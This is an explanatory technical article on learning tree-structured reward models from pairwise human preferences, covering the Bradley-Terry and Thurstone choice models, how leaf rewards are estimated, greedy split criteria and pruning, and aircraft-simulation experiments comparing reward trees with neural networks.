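# Tree-structured reward models learned from human preference comparisons

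## Learning a reward from comparisons, and what a reward tree is

A reward tree is a decision tree that scores what a machine-learning agent does. Its input describes one moment of behaviour, for example the altitude of a simulated aircraft and its distance from another one. A few yes-or-no tests sort that input into one of a small number of groups, each with a single number as its reward. Researchers fit these trees to people's choices between pairs of recorded behaviours, then train the agent to collect as much reward as it can. The usual reward model is a neural network, which can fit more patterns than a small tree but has thousands of weights that nobody can interpret.

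### Rewards, and why they are hard to write

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step the agent is in some state, takes an action and arrives in a new state, and this step is called a transition. A reward function assigns a number, the reward, to every state or transition. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to increase the total reward. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states and actions from one episode or clip, and its return is the sum of its rewards.

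In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. Where there is no score, somebody has to write the reward function. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where it is unclear how to write a reward based on a robot's sensor readings. A rough approximation often leads to behaviour that scores well but is not what anyone wanted. Writing the function can also be fiddly. In *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023) wrote a reward with fifteen terms for a landing task in a flight simulator, including g-force with a weight of 0.1, thrust with a weight of 0.025, and a penalty of 10 for touching the ground before the runway. They spent several hours on this function and two simpler ones, and they consider many other choices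 equally reasonable.

### Asking for a choice instead

People who cannot define good flying can often recognise it, so the experimenter shows a person two trajectories and asks which is better. The answer is called a preference label. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, cite psychological evidence that people compare options more easily and consistently than they give absolute scores, partly because comparing does not require them to keep a fixed scale in mind.

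People can label comparisons quickly. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, contractors watched clips one to two seconds long and took three to five seconds over a typical question, so a whole task needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. Their reward model was a neural network. Many experiments replace people with an oracle, a program that labels pairs using a reward function the experimenter already knows. This lets the experimenter measure how well the learned reward recovers the true one, but it also removes most of the difficulties of human judgement. The evidence on reward trees comes mainly from oracles.

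Turning choices into rewards can lose information about what people prefer. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, point out that pairwise preferences can express some goals that scalar rewards cannot. For example, someone may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No reward function can reproduce all three choices, because returns are numbers and numbers have a single order.

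### From returns to the chance of a choice

To learn from labels one needs an assumption about how a person's choices depend on the reward they have in mind. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write G(A) and G(B) for the returns of two trajectories. Then

P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(G(B) − G(A)) / β))

where β, the temperature, governs how often the person picks the trajectory with the lower return. Suppose the returns are 3 and 1 and β is 1. The chance that the person prefers the trajectory with return 3 is 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. With β at 2 it drops to 0.73, and as β approaches zero the better trajectory wins every time. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win.

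The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two trajectories' total rewards. Adding the same amount to every reward therefore doesn't change the prediction if the trajectories are equally long. Comparisons of such trajectories don't determine the zero point of the learned reward, so the sign of a leaf's reward has no meaning by itself.

The model gives two losses that measure how badly a candidate reward function fits the labels. The negative log-likelihood is the sum of −log P over all pairs, where P is the predicted probability of the choice the person made. In the example above, a label that agrees with the returns adds 0.13 to this loss, and a label that goes against them adds 2.13. The zero-one preference loss counts the pairs where the reward function fails to predict the person's choice (P is 0.5 or less), regardless of how confident the prediction was.

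Zero-one loss and negative log-likelihood can rank candidate reward functions differently. Suppose one reward function gives each of three labels a probability of 0.6. Its zero-one loss is 0 and its negative log-likelihood is 1.53. Another gives them probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.45. It gets one pair wrong, but its negative log-likelihood is lower, at 0.90. The choice of loss therefore affects which tree a method learns.

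Thurstone's law of comparative judgement, from 1927, is the counterpart of Bradley-Terry that uses a normal distribution. It treats the perceived quality of each trajectory as a normal variable. The probability that one trajectory is preferred to another is the standard normal cumulative distribution evaluated at the difference in their means divided by the standard deviation of the difference. With a difference of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.7, this gives 0.88, the same as Bradley-Terry. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, used Thurstone's model because its variances show where the reward estimate is uncertain, and so which pair to ask about next. They note that the two models often behave similarly.

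Both, as applied here, assume that a person scores every step independently and adds up the scores with equal weight. This assumption is convenient but not well supported. Bewley and Lecue list reasons to doubt it: people tend to remember the end and the most intense moments of an experience, and they may judge a trajectory by what nearly happened or what seems about to happen. Bewley and Lecue tried to reduce the memory effect by looping the two videos side by side with no time limit. Christiano and colleagues made a different adjustment, assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because the rate of human error does not fall to zero as the gap in quality grows.

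Bradley-Terry is still the default. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) starts from it, and *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) calls it a standard assumption but also develops a method for noiseless labels.

### What a decision tree is

The other choice is the form of the reward function. A decision tree starts at a root, and each node applies a test that sends the input left or right until it reaches an end point, called a leaf. In a reward tree, each leaf holds one reward value for all inputs that reach it. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, formally describes a tree as a function whose tests divide the input space into non-overlapping regions and whose value is constant on each region.

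Here is an invented reward tree with three leaves, for an aircraft that has to follow another at a safe height. The root tests whether altitude is below 50. If it is, the input goes to the leaf "low", with reward −1. If not, a second node tests whether the distance to the other aircraft is below 30. If it is, the input goes to the leaf "close", with reward +1; otherwise it goes to the leaf "far", with reward 0. A five-step trajectory, A, runs through this tree as follows.

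| Step | Altitude | Distance | Leaf | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 60 | far | 0 |
| 2 | 70 | 45 | far | 0 |
| 3 | 45 | 28 | low | −1 |
| 4 | 55 | 25 | close | +1 |
| 5 | 60 | 22 | close | +1 |

Its return is 1. Multiplying the number of steps in each leaf by the leaf's reward and adding the results gives the same figure, with two steps in "far", one in "low" and two in "close". Trajectory B is identical except that the aircraft is at altitude 65 in step 3. That step falls in "close", so B's return is 3. With β at 1, the tree predicts that a person prefers B with probability 0.88, and anyone can trace the prediction to the one step where A's altitude is below 50.

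Both tests in this tree are axis-aligned splits, meaning each compares one feature with one threshold. An oblique split compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold, for instance testing whether 0.7 × altitude − 0.2 × distance is below 30. One oblique split can capture a slanted boundary that an axis-aligned tree would have to approximate with a series of small steps. Oblique splits are harder to read, though, and become more so as the number of features grows. Bewley and colleagues described each moment of flight by 30 features, so an oblique split using all of them would explain little to a pilot.

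Trees also differ in how they route an input. In a hard tree, each input follows one path to one leaf. In a soft tree, each node assigns a probability to each branch, and the output is an average over all the leaves, weighted by those probabilities. Soft trees usually have oblique splits, and Marton remarks that people commonly use "soft" and "oblique" interchangeably. The two properties are separate, though, since hard oblique trees exist.

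### Between a weighted sum and a network

Early work on learning from preferences mostly used linear rewards, with one weight per feature. These are easy to read but cannot express much. A linear reward that favours altitude increases by the same amount for an extra metre at 4,000 metres as at 40, so it cannot represent a safety floor unless somebody supplies "below 50" as a feature. Linear rewards are still used where their simplicity helps. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* keeps the reward linear to suit its procedure for choosing queries, and treats the features as something to be worked out too. Neural networks can represent the safety floor and nearly anything else, but they are unreadable.

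Bewley and colleagues present the reward tree as a "third way". It handles thresholds and conditions naturally, such as the example's rule that distance counts only once the altitude is safe. It handles smooth change less well. A tree has to approximate a reward that falls steadily with distance by a series of steps, and finer steps take more leaves, which makes the tree harder to read. Linear rewards are therefore not a simple special case of trees, and "in between" describes a compromise rather than a strict order. Much of the readability also comes from the features. A test on altitude is meaningful because an engineer chose altitude as an input, whereas a test on one pixel of an image would mean very little.

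### A short history

In 2021, Bewley and Lecue proposed learning axis-aligned reward trees from preferences, and tested the idea with both oracles and people. Bewley and colleagues say this was the first time anyone had learned reward trees from human feedback, or without access to any true reward. They name one precursor, in which Sheikh and co-authors evolved trees to turn an environment's sparse reward into a denser one. The aircraft studies of 2022 and 2023 revised the method and used only oracle labels. Bewley's doctoral thesis, *Tree Models for Interpretable Agents*, awarded in January 2024, presents this work alongside trees that describe an agent's policy and its environment.

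Akansha Kalra and Daniel Brown at the University of Utah introduced soft reward trees in a 2022 workshop paper, *Interpretable Reward Learning via Differentiable Decision Trees*, and followed it with the full version, *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (2023). Their model adapts the soft tree that Frosst and Hinton built for classification in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (2017). It takes images as input, which had not been attempted in the axis-aligned work.

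The two groups disagree about which drawbacks are acceptable. Kalra and Brown object that the earlier method needs a complicated multi-stage procedure and hand-made features. Bewley and colleagues object that trees trained by gradient descent are oblique, and so lose much of the readability that was the reason for using a tree.

### Why gradient descent fails on a hard tree

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how the loss would change if each parameter moved by a tiny amount, then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This method works for the leaf rewards of a hard tree, because returns change smoothly with them, but it has trouble with the tests.

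For trajectories A and B, with a label that prefers B, moving the altitude threshold from 50 to 49 doesn't change the loss, because every step still lands in a leaf with the same reward. The negative log-likelihood stays at 0.13 for every threshold above 45 and up to 65. Outside that range the two trajectories have equal returns, so the prediction is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The loss is therefore flat except for two jumps. The gradient is zero on the flat parts, which gives the algorithm no direction to move in, and it does not exist at the jumps. In *GradTree*, Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues (2023) identify this obstacle and a second one. The choice of which feature to test is a whole number, so there is nothing halfway between "altitude" and "distance".

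One way to learn the tests is to search without gradients, trying many possible splits and keeping whichever helps most at that moment. Bewley and his co-authors used this method, called greedy growth. It yields hard, axis-aligned trees, but the split that looks best now may be a poor start for the tree as a whole. Checking every possible tree is impractical because finding the optimal one is NP-hard and the number of candidates grows very quickly with depth. The other way, used by Kalra and Brown, is to soften the tests so that a small shift in a threshold slightly changes the routing probabilities, and therefore the loss. Gradient descent can then adjust all the tests together, but the result is an average over leaves, and anyone who wants a single readable path has to harden the tree afterwards.

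The divide is less sharp than when these methods appeared. Marton and colleagues train hard, axis-aligned trees by gradient descent, using the hard test to compute the output and a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. Panda, Genest and Easwaran (2026) criticise that mismatch in *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* and rewrite a hard oblique tree as an equivalent neural network, which ordinary gradient descent can train. Their experiments cover classification, regression and control policies, but not rewards learned from preferences.

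## From comparisons to a reward for each leaf

Greedy growth tries thousands of possible splits and needs new leaf rewards for each one, so calculating those rewards has to be fast. The labels don't give these rewards directly, because a label compares two whole trajectories, while a leaf covers single moments from many trajectories. Bewley and Lecue therefore calculate the rewards in two stages, as do the later aircraft studies. The first stage uses the labels to give every trajectory a score, which estimates its return. The second stage holds the tree's tests fixed and divides the scores among the leaves.

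### Scoring trajectories by least squares

In the 2021 method, each label is a probability y that trajectory i is better than trajectory j. The inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution, Φ⁻¹, turns this probability into a gap between two scores. A probability of 0.5 gives a gap of 0, and 0.9 gives a gap of 1.28. Bewley and Lecue use Thurstone's "Case V", a simplification in which every difference between two trajectories has a standard deviation of 1. They then look for the scores g that minimise

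Σ [Φ⁻¹(y) − (gᵢ − gⱼ)]²

where the sum runs over all the labels. They acknowledge that the Case V assumption biases the scores somewhat.

A probability of 1 would correspond to an infinite gap, so Bewley and Lecue keep all labels between 0.1 and 0.9. Their oracle labels each pair 0.9 or 0.1, or 0.5 for a tie. Their human participants rated each pair on a scale from 0 to 10, which the method maps onto the same range. A rating of 7, mildly in favour of the right-hand video, becomes a probability of 0.66 that its trajectory is better.

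Suppose an oracle prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C. Each label corresponds to a gap of 1.28, but the gap between A and C must equal the sum of the other two. Least squares gives A, B and C scores of 0.85, 0 and −0.85, so the gap between A and C is 1.71. The loss penalizes this gap for being too large, even though the ranking is right.

Scores are comparable across all trajectories only if a chain of comparisons links every trajectory to every other. If the labels compare only A with B and C with D, adding 100 to the scores of both C and D leaves the fit unchanged. In other words, the graph with trajectories as points and comparisons as lines must be connected. Csató (2015), in *A graph interpretation of the least squares ranking method*, explains that a connected graph makes the least-squares scores unique once a zero point is also fixed, for example by making the scores sum to zero. Without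 a zero point, the solution isn't unique because the matrix in the equations has no inverse. Bewley and Lecue keep the graph connected by including in each new pair a trajectory that already has a label.

### The return to Bradley-Terry

In the 2022 paper, Bewley and colleagues replace least squares with the negative log-likelihood of the Bradley-Terry model:

Σ log(1 + exp(g of the rejected trajectory − g of the preferred one))

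They minimise this by gradient descent, which works here because the scores are ordinary numbers and no tree is involved yet. They give consistency with other research as their reason for the change, and report that it makes little difference to the result. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning*, add that the change removes the need to limit the labels to a range, a step that biases the probabilities.

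Bewley and Lecue had already tried Bradley-Terry and rejected it. They fitted it with two algorithms, and both tended to give most trajectories values very close to 0 and a few outliers values several orders of magnitude higher, so the outliers dominated the leaf rewards. A single wrong label also often reordered the whole ranking, which would be a serious problem with human labellers. Least squares spread the values much more evenly.

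The scale of the scores may explain part of this. One of the two algorithms comes from *Rank Centrality* (Negahban, Oh and Shah, 2012). In its model, each item has a positive weight w, and item i beats item j with probability wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ). This is the Bradley-Terry model with w equal to exp(g). Evenly spaced scores of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 correspond to weights of 1, 7, 55, 403 and 2,981, so returns based on the weights would cluster near the bottom, with a few much larger values. Bewley and Lecue don't mention converting the weights to logarithms, whereas the 2022 method works with g from the start.

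Undefeated trajectories can also produce outliers. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2021) restates the condition for a finite Bradley-Terry solution: however the items are divided into two groups, some item in the first group must have beaten an item in the second. A trajectory that has won all its comparisons breaks this condition, so raising its score always lowers the loss. A trajectory with only one comparison also breaks it, because it has either never lost or never won.

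This matters for the main aircraft experiments, where the oracle makes no mistakes. Its best trajectory never loses a comparison, so the loss function has no finite minimum. To keep the scores finite, Bewley and colleagues' 2023 study stops the descent once the loss changes by less than 0.00001 between steps, then rescales the scores so that their standard deviation equals the average trajectory length. Rescaling fixes the overall spread, but the relative spacing of the scores still depends partly on when the descent stopped.

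### Sharing a score among the leaves

The labels don't reveal which moments made a trajectory good. Bewley and Lecue assume that every moment contributed equally. A trajectory with score gᵢ and Tᵢ steps therefore contributes gᵢ/Tᵢ at each step, and the reward of a leaf is the average contribution of the steps inside it:

r = Σ nᵢ(gᵢ/Tᵢ) / Σ nᵢ

Here nᵢ is the number of steps that trajectory i spends in the leaf.

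Take a tree with two leaves, "goal" with a true reward of 1 and "elsewhere" with a true reward of 0. Suppose stage one has worked perfectly, so each score equals the true return.

| Trajectory | Steps in "goal" | Steps in "elsewhere" | Score | Score per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 8 | 0.8 |
| B | 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.2 |

The estimated reward for "goal" is (8 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.2) / 10, or 0.68. For "elsewhere" it is (2 × 0.8 + 8 × 0.2) / 10, or 0.32. The order is right, but the gap has shrunk from 1 to 0.36 because each leaf's estimate includes some of the credit or blame that belongs to the other.

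More data of the same kind doesn't help. A thousand trajectories, half like A and half like B, give the same 0.68 and 0.32. With two leaves, equal lengths and perfect scores, the gap shrinks by a factor of

Var(p) / (p̄(1 − p̄))

where p is the share of its time that a trajectory spends in "goal" and p̄ is the average of p. In the example this is 0.09 / 0.25, or 0.36. The factor reaches 1 only if every trajectory stays in one leaf throughout, and it falls to 0 if all trajectories divide their time in the same way. Data in which trajectories behave very differently from one another therefore give better leaf rewards.

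If all episodes last equally long, shrinkage between two leaves doesn't change which policy is best, but it does weaken the predicted preferences. The tree gives A a return of 6.08 and B a return of 3.92, a difference of 2.16 instead of 6.

Bewley and Lecue also calculate a variance for each leaf, which is the average squared distance between the leaf's reward and the per-step scores that went into it:

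v = Σ nᵢ(gᵢ/Tᵢ − r)² / Σ nᵢ

Both leaves in the example have a variance of 0.0576, or a standard deviation of 0.24. Thurstone's model combines these variances with the predicted returns and gives a probability of 0.86 that A is preferable to B. The variance measures how much the reward estimates from trajectories passing through a leaf differ, not how far the leaf's reward is from its true value.

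### Credit for being on the way

With three leaves, the averaging can get the order wrong. Suppose A spends its two steps outside "goal" in a corridor leading to it, and a new test gives this corridor its own leaf. The corridor's true reward is 0, and B never goes there. The scores stay at 8 and 2.

| Leaf | True reward | Estimated reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| goal | 1 | 0.68 | 0.24 |
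| corridor | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| elsewhere | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

The corridor now has the highest reward, because only the good trajectory passes through it. "Goal" has a lower reward because B also spent a little time there. An agent that stays in the corridor for ten steps collects a learned return of 8 but a true return of 0, while ten steps in "goal" give a learned return of 6.8. This is how causal confusion arises in the method, which ends up rewarding something that merely accompanies good behaviour.

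The error is not visible in the labels or the variances. The tree still predicts that A is better than B, and its confidence rises from 0.86 to 0.998. The corridor's standard deviation is 0 because all its steps come from one trajectory, so the worst estimate in the tree looks certain. Something similar happened in an aircraft tree that Bewley and colleagues learned from oracle labels, where one leaf's reward came entirely from a single step of the eighth-best trajectory.

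A counterexample in the data would correct the corridor's reward. If a third trajectory spends all ten steps in the corridor and scores 0, the corridor's reward drops to 1.6 / 12, or 0.13. The method therefore needs trajectories that enter the corridor and then fail. Bewley and Lecue suspect that their data had too few of these when a tree learned from human labels went wrong in a maze task.

### Why all the rewards have one sign

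Comparisons of equally long trajectories don't determine the zero point of the reward scale, so the researcher has to choose it. In the 2022 method, Bewley and colleagues shift the scores until either the lowest or the highest is zero, so every nonzero leaf reward has the same sign.

One reason is that the sign affects whether an agent benefits from a longer episode. With leaf rewards of 0.68 and 0.32, every extra step adds to the return, so an agent that can end the episode has an incentive to delay ending it. Subtracting 1 from both gives −0.32 and −0.68, so every extra step lowers the return. Bewley and colleagues used negative rewards for their landing task, where an early end usually means success. Their other two tasks always last 20 steps, so the sign makes no difference to the agent there, and they chose positive rewards.

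The other reason is readability, since people find it awkward to weigh "more of a negative reward" against "less of a positive reward" when they compare leaves. Bewley and colleagues call this impression anecdotal and suggest testing it.

They also argue that the shift does not affect how well the model reproduces preferences. This is true for the trajectory scores, but not always for the leaf rewards when trajectories differ in length. Suppose a 10-step trajectory with a score of 10 stays in one leaf, and a 20-step trajectory with a score of 16 stays in another. The leaf rewards are 1 and 0.8. Subtracting 20 from both scores changes the leaf rewards to −1 and −0.2, which reverses their order. Landing episodes can vary in length, so the choice of sign may also affect which leaf gets the higher reward in that task.

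### More exact methods that failed

Bewley and Lecue tried two more sophisticated ways to calculate leaf rewards before settling on the average. They describe the results in words, without figures.

They first tried a second least-squares regression, which finds the leaf rewards whose sums best match the trajectory scores. In the two-leaf example this recovers the true rewards of 1 and 0 exactly, but it is much more sensitive than averaging to errors in the scores. Suppose we add a trajectory with eight steps in "goal", one in "elsewhere" and one in a new leaf that no other trajectory visits. Its true return is 8, but stage one scores it 11. The regression assigns the whole error to the new leaf, giving it a reward of 3, while the average gives it 1.1. Both are wrong, since the true reward is 0, but an average can never exceed the highest per-step score. Bewley and Lecue saw the same pattern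 in practice. Leaves that only very good or very bad trajectories had visited, even for a single step, got extreme rewards, and many others got almost none.

The regression was also slow. Splitting one leaf changes the best reward for all the others, so the algorithm had to solve the whole regression again for each possible threshold. With averages, a split affects only the two new leaves, and standard regression-tree software can grow the tree.

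The other attempt skipped the trajectory scores and used TrueSkill, a Microsoft system that estimates the skill of individual video game players from the results of team matches. Bewley and Lecue treated each leaf as a player, each trajectory as a team and each label as a match result. TrueSkill allows for players who take part in only some of a match, so they could account for the share of time a trajectory spends in each leaf. For a fixed tree, the rewards were robust and highly plausible. But TrueSkill had to start again whenever a leaf split in two, which took seconds for each threshold tested. At one second each, testing 10,000 thresholds for a single split would take nearly three hours.

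Speed matters less once the tree has stopped growing, so a researcher could use averages during growth and then refit the leaf rewards more carefully. The published algorithms don't include this step. A Bradley-Terry refit would need a penalty on large rewards, because with error-free labels it can keep lowering the loss by making the rewards larger.

### Do people add up moments?

Both the learned return and the even sharing of scores treat a trajectory as a sum of separate moments. Two trajectories that spend the same number of steps in each leaf therefore have the same return, regardless of order. For example, an aircraft that starts far away and finishes close gets the same return as one that starts close and drifts off. A person would probably prefer the first, which fits people's tendency to remember endings, part of what psychologists call the peak-end rule. Features that describe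 change, such as closing speed, can help, and the aircraft studies include several.

Showing the two videos side by side, as Bewley and Lecue did, also avoids an ordering effect. If people watch one video after the other, the first can anchor their judgment of the second.

Bewley and Lecue see judgements about near misses and expected outcomes as a more fundamental problem. Someone may reject a trajectory because a car almost hit a wall, although the recording shows no collision. Stage two then spreads the blame over every step, including the harmless ones. Bewley and Lecue cite a review by Knox and co-authors, who suggest that people judge a mix of past and expected future behaviour, but also note that methods which ignore the future have had some success. The sum lets an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm maximise the learned reward, but Bewley and Lecue call for a more psychologically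 plausible replacement.

In the aircraft tasks, Bewley and colleagues altered the oracle so that it gave earlier steps less weight when comparing trajectories, instead of weighting all steps equally. Both trees and neural networks performed well, which suggests that the method can tolerate some bias towards recent events. But the oracle still used a sum over individual steps, so the test doesn't cover judgements about near misses or expected outcomes.

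## Choosing and pruning the splits, and the comparison with neural networks

Once a tree's tests are chosen, averaging the trajectory scores gives each leaf a reward. To choose the tests, Bewley and his co-authors start with a single leaf that covers everything, add one test at a time, and then remove the tests that contribute too little.

### Growing the tree

A tree with only one leaf gives every moment of behaviour the same reward, so all trajectories of equal length have the same return and the tree can't predict which of them a person will prefer. A split replaces a leaf with a test and two new leaves, so choosing a split means choosing a leaf, a feature and a threshold.

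Infinitely many thresholds are possible, but any two in the same gap between neighbouring recorded values split the data identically. If the recorded altitudes are 45, 55, 60, 70 and 80, every threshold above 45 and up to 55 sends the same steps left and right. Bewley and colleagues therefore try only the midpoints between neighbouring values, which here are 50, 57.5, 65 and 75. The exact position within a gap matters only for altitudes the agent has not visited yet.

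The algorithm tries splitting every leaf at every midpoint of every feature. For each split, it calculates the rewards of the two new leaves. It keeps the split that gives the best result, then repeats the search on the larger tree. By the end of the main aircraft experiments, the data consist of 200 trajectories of about 20 steps, with 30 features per step. Each feature therefore has up to 4,000 values, and the algorithm must try roughly 120,000 splits before each addition to the tree.

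The search is greedy, meaning it looks only one split ahead and does not revisit earlier choices while the tree is growing. In the 2022 method, the tree stops growing when no single split reduces the number of wrongly predicted comparisons, or when it reaches 100 leaves.

### Two ways to judge a split

In their original method, Bewley and Lecue look for the split that most reduces the spread of scores within leaves. They measure the spread in a leaf by its residual sum of squares, which is the leaf's variance multiplied by its number of steps. Minimising the total over all leaves is the rule used by CART (Classification and Regression Trees), the classic algorithm for fitting a tree to numbers. If a split creates leaves with N₁ and N₂ steps and rewards r₁ and r₂, the total falls by

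N₁N₂ / (N₁ + N₂) × (r₁ − r₂)²

The variance criterion therefore favours splits that create two large leaves with very different rewards. It is fast to compute, because moving a threshold past one more step changes only a few running totals. But it uses the labels only indirectly, through the trajectory scores. A split can make the scores within each leaf much more alike without changing any prediction about which trajectory is better.

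Suppose three ten-step trajectories have scores of 10 (A), 2 (B) and 0 (C), and the preference labels are A over B, A over C, and B over C. The tree currently has two leaves, "close" and "far". A spends four steps in "close" and six in "far", while B and C spend all their steps in "far". The reward is 1 for "close" and 0.31 for "far", so A has a return of 5.8, and B and C both have 3.1. The tree gets both of A's comparisons right but can't rank B and C. Now suppose "far" can be split by speed, which would separate A's steps from the rest, or by roll, which would separate C's.

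| Split of "far" | Fall in the sum of squares | Returns of A, B and C | Comparisons still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (A from B and C) | 3.74 | 10, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Roll (C from A and B) | 1.54 | 7, 5, 0 | 0 |

The variance criterion selects the speed test, which widens a gap that was already in the right direction but corrects no errors. Another split can then separate B from C, but the tree then has four leaves instead of three.

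In 2022, Bewley and colleagues introduced a more direct criterion, which chooses the split that most reduces the zero-one preference loss. In the example, this selects the roll test. The criterion takes more computation because each candidate split changes the returns of all trajectories that pass through the leaf, so the algorithm has to recheck their comparisons.

The zero-one criterion is also coarser because it only counts comparisons. With 1,000 labels and 120,000 candidates, many splits must tie, and the published pseudocode has no rule for choosing among them. The criterion also ignores the size of the differences between returns. In the example, the speed test reproduces A's score of 10 exactly and puts B only 1 away from its score, while the roll test gives B a return of 5 instead of 2. An agent trains on the size of the rewards as well as their order, so it is not obvious in advance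 which criterion is better for training.

The negative log-likelihood does take size into account, but Bewley and colleagues tried it as a split criterion and found it far slower and more prone to overfitting. One likely reason is that a split can lower this loss just by making correct predictions more confident, so the search can nearly always find another split to add.

### Splits that help only in pairs

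A greedy search can miss two tests that are useful together but useless alone. Suppose that flying fast is good when the other aircraft is far away, because it closes the gap, but bad when it is close. Four ten-step trajectories each stay in one condition throughout:

| Trajectory | Distance | Speed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | far | fast | 10 |
| B | far | slow | 0 |
| C | close | fast | 0 |
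| D | close | slow | 10 |

The labels rank both A and D above both B and C, which makes four comparisons. A test on distance puts one good and one bad trajectory in each leaf, so both leaves get a reward of 0.5 and all four returns stay equal. A test on speed does the same, so neither test alone reduces the variance or corrects a comparison. But once the distance test is in place, a speed test in the "far" leaf corrects three of the four comparisons, and a speed test in the "close" leaf corrects the last one.

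The zero-one method stops at a single leaf here because no first split helps. Real data are rarely so evenly balanced, and in a large dataset some split will usually correct a few comparisons by chance. Bewley and Lecue's variance method is less likely to stop early. It keeps splitting up to a size limit and then uses pruning to find the best size, so it can find the useful second test by chance.

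Optimal-tree methods avoid the problem by considering all the tests together. According to Marton, they usually treat learning the tree as a mixed-integer optimisation problem, in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers, and minimise classification errors plus a penalty for tree size. A branch-and-bound search then rules out whole groups of trees that provably cannot beat the best one found so far.

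These methods suit data where each example falls into one leaf and has its own label. A trajectory usually passes through several leaves, so whether the tree predicts a comparison correctly depends on rewards in different parts of the tree, and the search can't optimise one branch separately from the others. There seems to be no published optimal-tree method for preferences over trajectories. Bewley and colleagues suggest going beyond greedy splits in future work.

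### Pruning

After growth, the algorithm shrinks the tree again. One pruning step removes a test whose two branches both end in leaves, and merges those leaves into one. Repeating this until a single leaf remains gives a sequence of nested trees, each contained in the one before. The algorithm then selects the tree with the lowest value of

loss + α × number of leaves

where α is the price of a leaf.

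Bewley and Lecue prune the splits in the reverse of the order they were added. Their loss is the squared error between predicted and labelled preferences, so the labels directly influence the tree's final size even in the variance method. In a maze task with oracle labels, the total was lowest at nine leaves. The 2022 method instead uses the zero-one loss and, at each step, removes the split whose removal does the least harm, regardless of when it was added.

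This freedom means that pruning can shorten the tree even when there is no penalty on the number of leaves. In the zero-one method, every split corrected at least one comparison when it was added, so undoing the latest split always raises the loss. But an older split may have become useless because later splits changed the returns it helped to order. Removing it can leave the loss unchanged or even reduce it.

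For the aircraft tasks, Bewley and colleagues set α to 0.005 after an informal search. They define the zero-one loss as a count but plot it as a share of the comparisons, and the effect of α depends on which one the formula uses. If it uses the share, a leaf is worth keeping only if it corrects more than five of every 1,000 comparisons. If it uses the count, α would only break ties, because even 100 leaves would add 0.5 to the total.

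Smaller trees may be safer as well as easier to read. Bewley and colleagues cite work by Tien and co-authors in which reward models with more capacity had a higher risk of causal confusion.

### The aircraft-handling experiment

Bewley and colleagues tested both criteria against a neural network in a simple flight simulator. The agent flies one jet, and a second jet serves as a reference. Oracles supplied all the labels, using these reward functions:

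| Task | What the agent has to do | What the oracle rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Follow | Turn round and fly in formation with a jet on a straight course | Being close, not moving apart, and matching the other jet's upward direction |
| Chase | Pursue a jet that moves erratically | A distance of 20, a clear line of sight and upright flight, with a penalty of 100 below altitude 50 |
| Land | Approach a runway, where the reference jet marks the ideal landing position | Fifteen terms, including steady descent and low g-force |

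Follow and Chase last 20 steps of about one second each, and Land lasts at most 25. Engineers with experience of aerospace simulation helped choose the 30 features, which include distance, altitude, roll, speed and rates of change. The Follow oracle uses only three features and the Chase oracle four, so part of the problem is finding the ones that matter.

Each run produced 200 trajectories and 1,000 comparisons, about 5% of the 19,900 possible pairs. After every episode, the oracle compared the new trajectory with a few randomly chosen earlier ones, and the algorithm updated the reward model. Bewley and colleagues repeated each combination of task and model ten times.

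The network had three layers of 256 units and learned by gradient descent on the negative log-likelihood. All models used the same data collection procedure and the same type of agent, PETS, which plans its actions with a learned model of how the aircraft moves. At each step, the agent simulates possible sequences of ten actions, finds one with a high predicted reward, takes the first action and plans again. Bewley and colleagues trained the movement model beforehand on 100,000 random transitions and kept it fixed while learning the reward.

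Planning with PETS made the experiment much faster. Bewley and Lecue had used soft actor-critic, which on Follow needed about 50,000 episodes and nine hours to match what PETS achieved in 200 episodes and an hour or less. A human labeller would have spent most of those nine hours waiting for the next set of comparisons.

### How well the agents flew

The main measure is the oracle regret ratio:

(G_true − G_learned) / (G_true − G_random)

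Each G is the typical return of agents that used the true reward, agents that used the learned reward, or a random policy, all measured with the oracle's reward function. For example, if these returns are −400, −520 and −1,400, the ratio is 120 / 1,000, or 0.12. A ratio of 0 means the learned reward worked as well as the true one, and a ratio of 1 means the agent did no better than the random policy. The table gives the median of the ten repeats, with the best repeat in brackets.

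| Task | Neural network | Zero-one tree | Variance tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 (−0.010) | 0.120 (0.057) | 0.284 (0.158) |
| Chase | −0.030 (−0.051) | 0.040 (−0.011) | 0.126 (0.065) |
| Land | 0.014 (−0.030) | 0.050 (0.011) | 0.062 (0.010) |

The network has the lowest median regret in every task. The trees have about 20 leaves, and those that use the zero-one criterion lose 4% to 12% of the gap between the true reward and random behaviour. Their median regret is lower than that of the variance-criterion trees in every task. On Follow, the zero-one criterion cuts regret by more than half, but on Land it makes little difference, and the best trees of the two kinds perform almost equally well.

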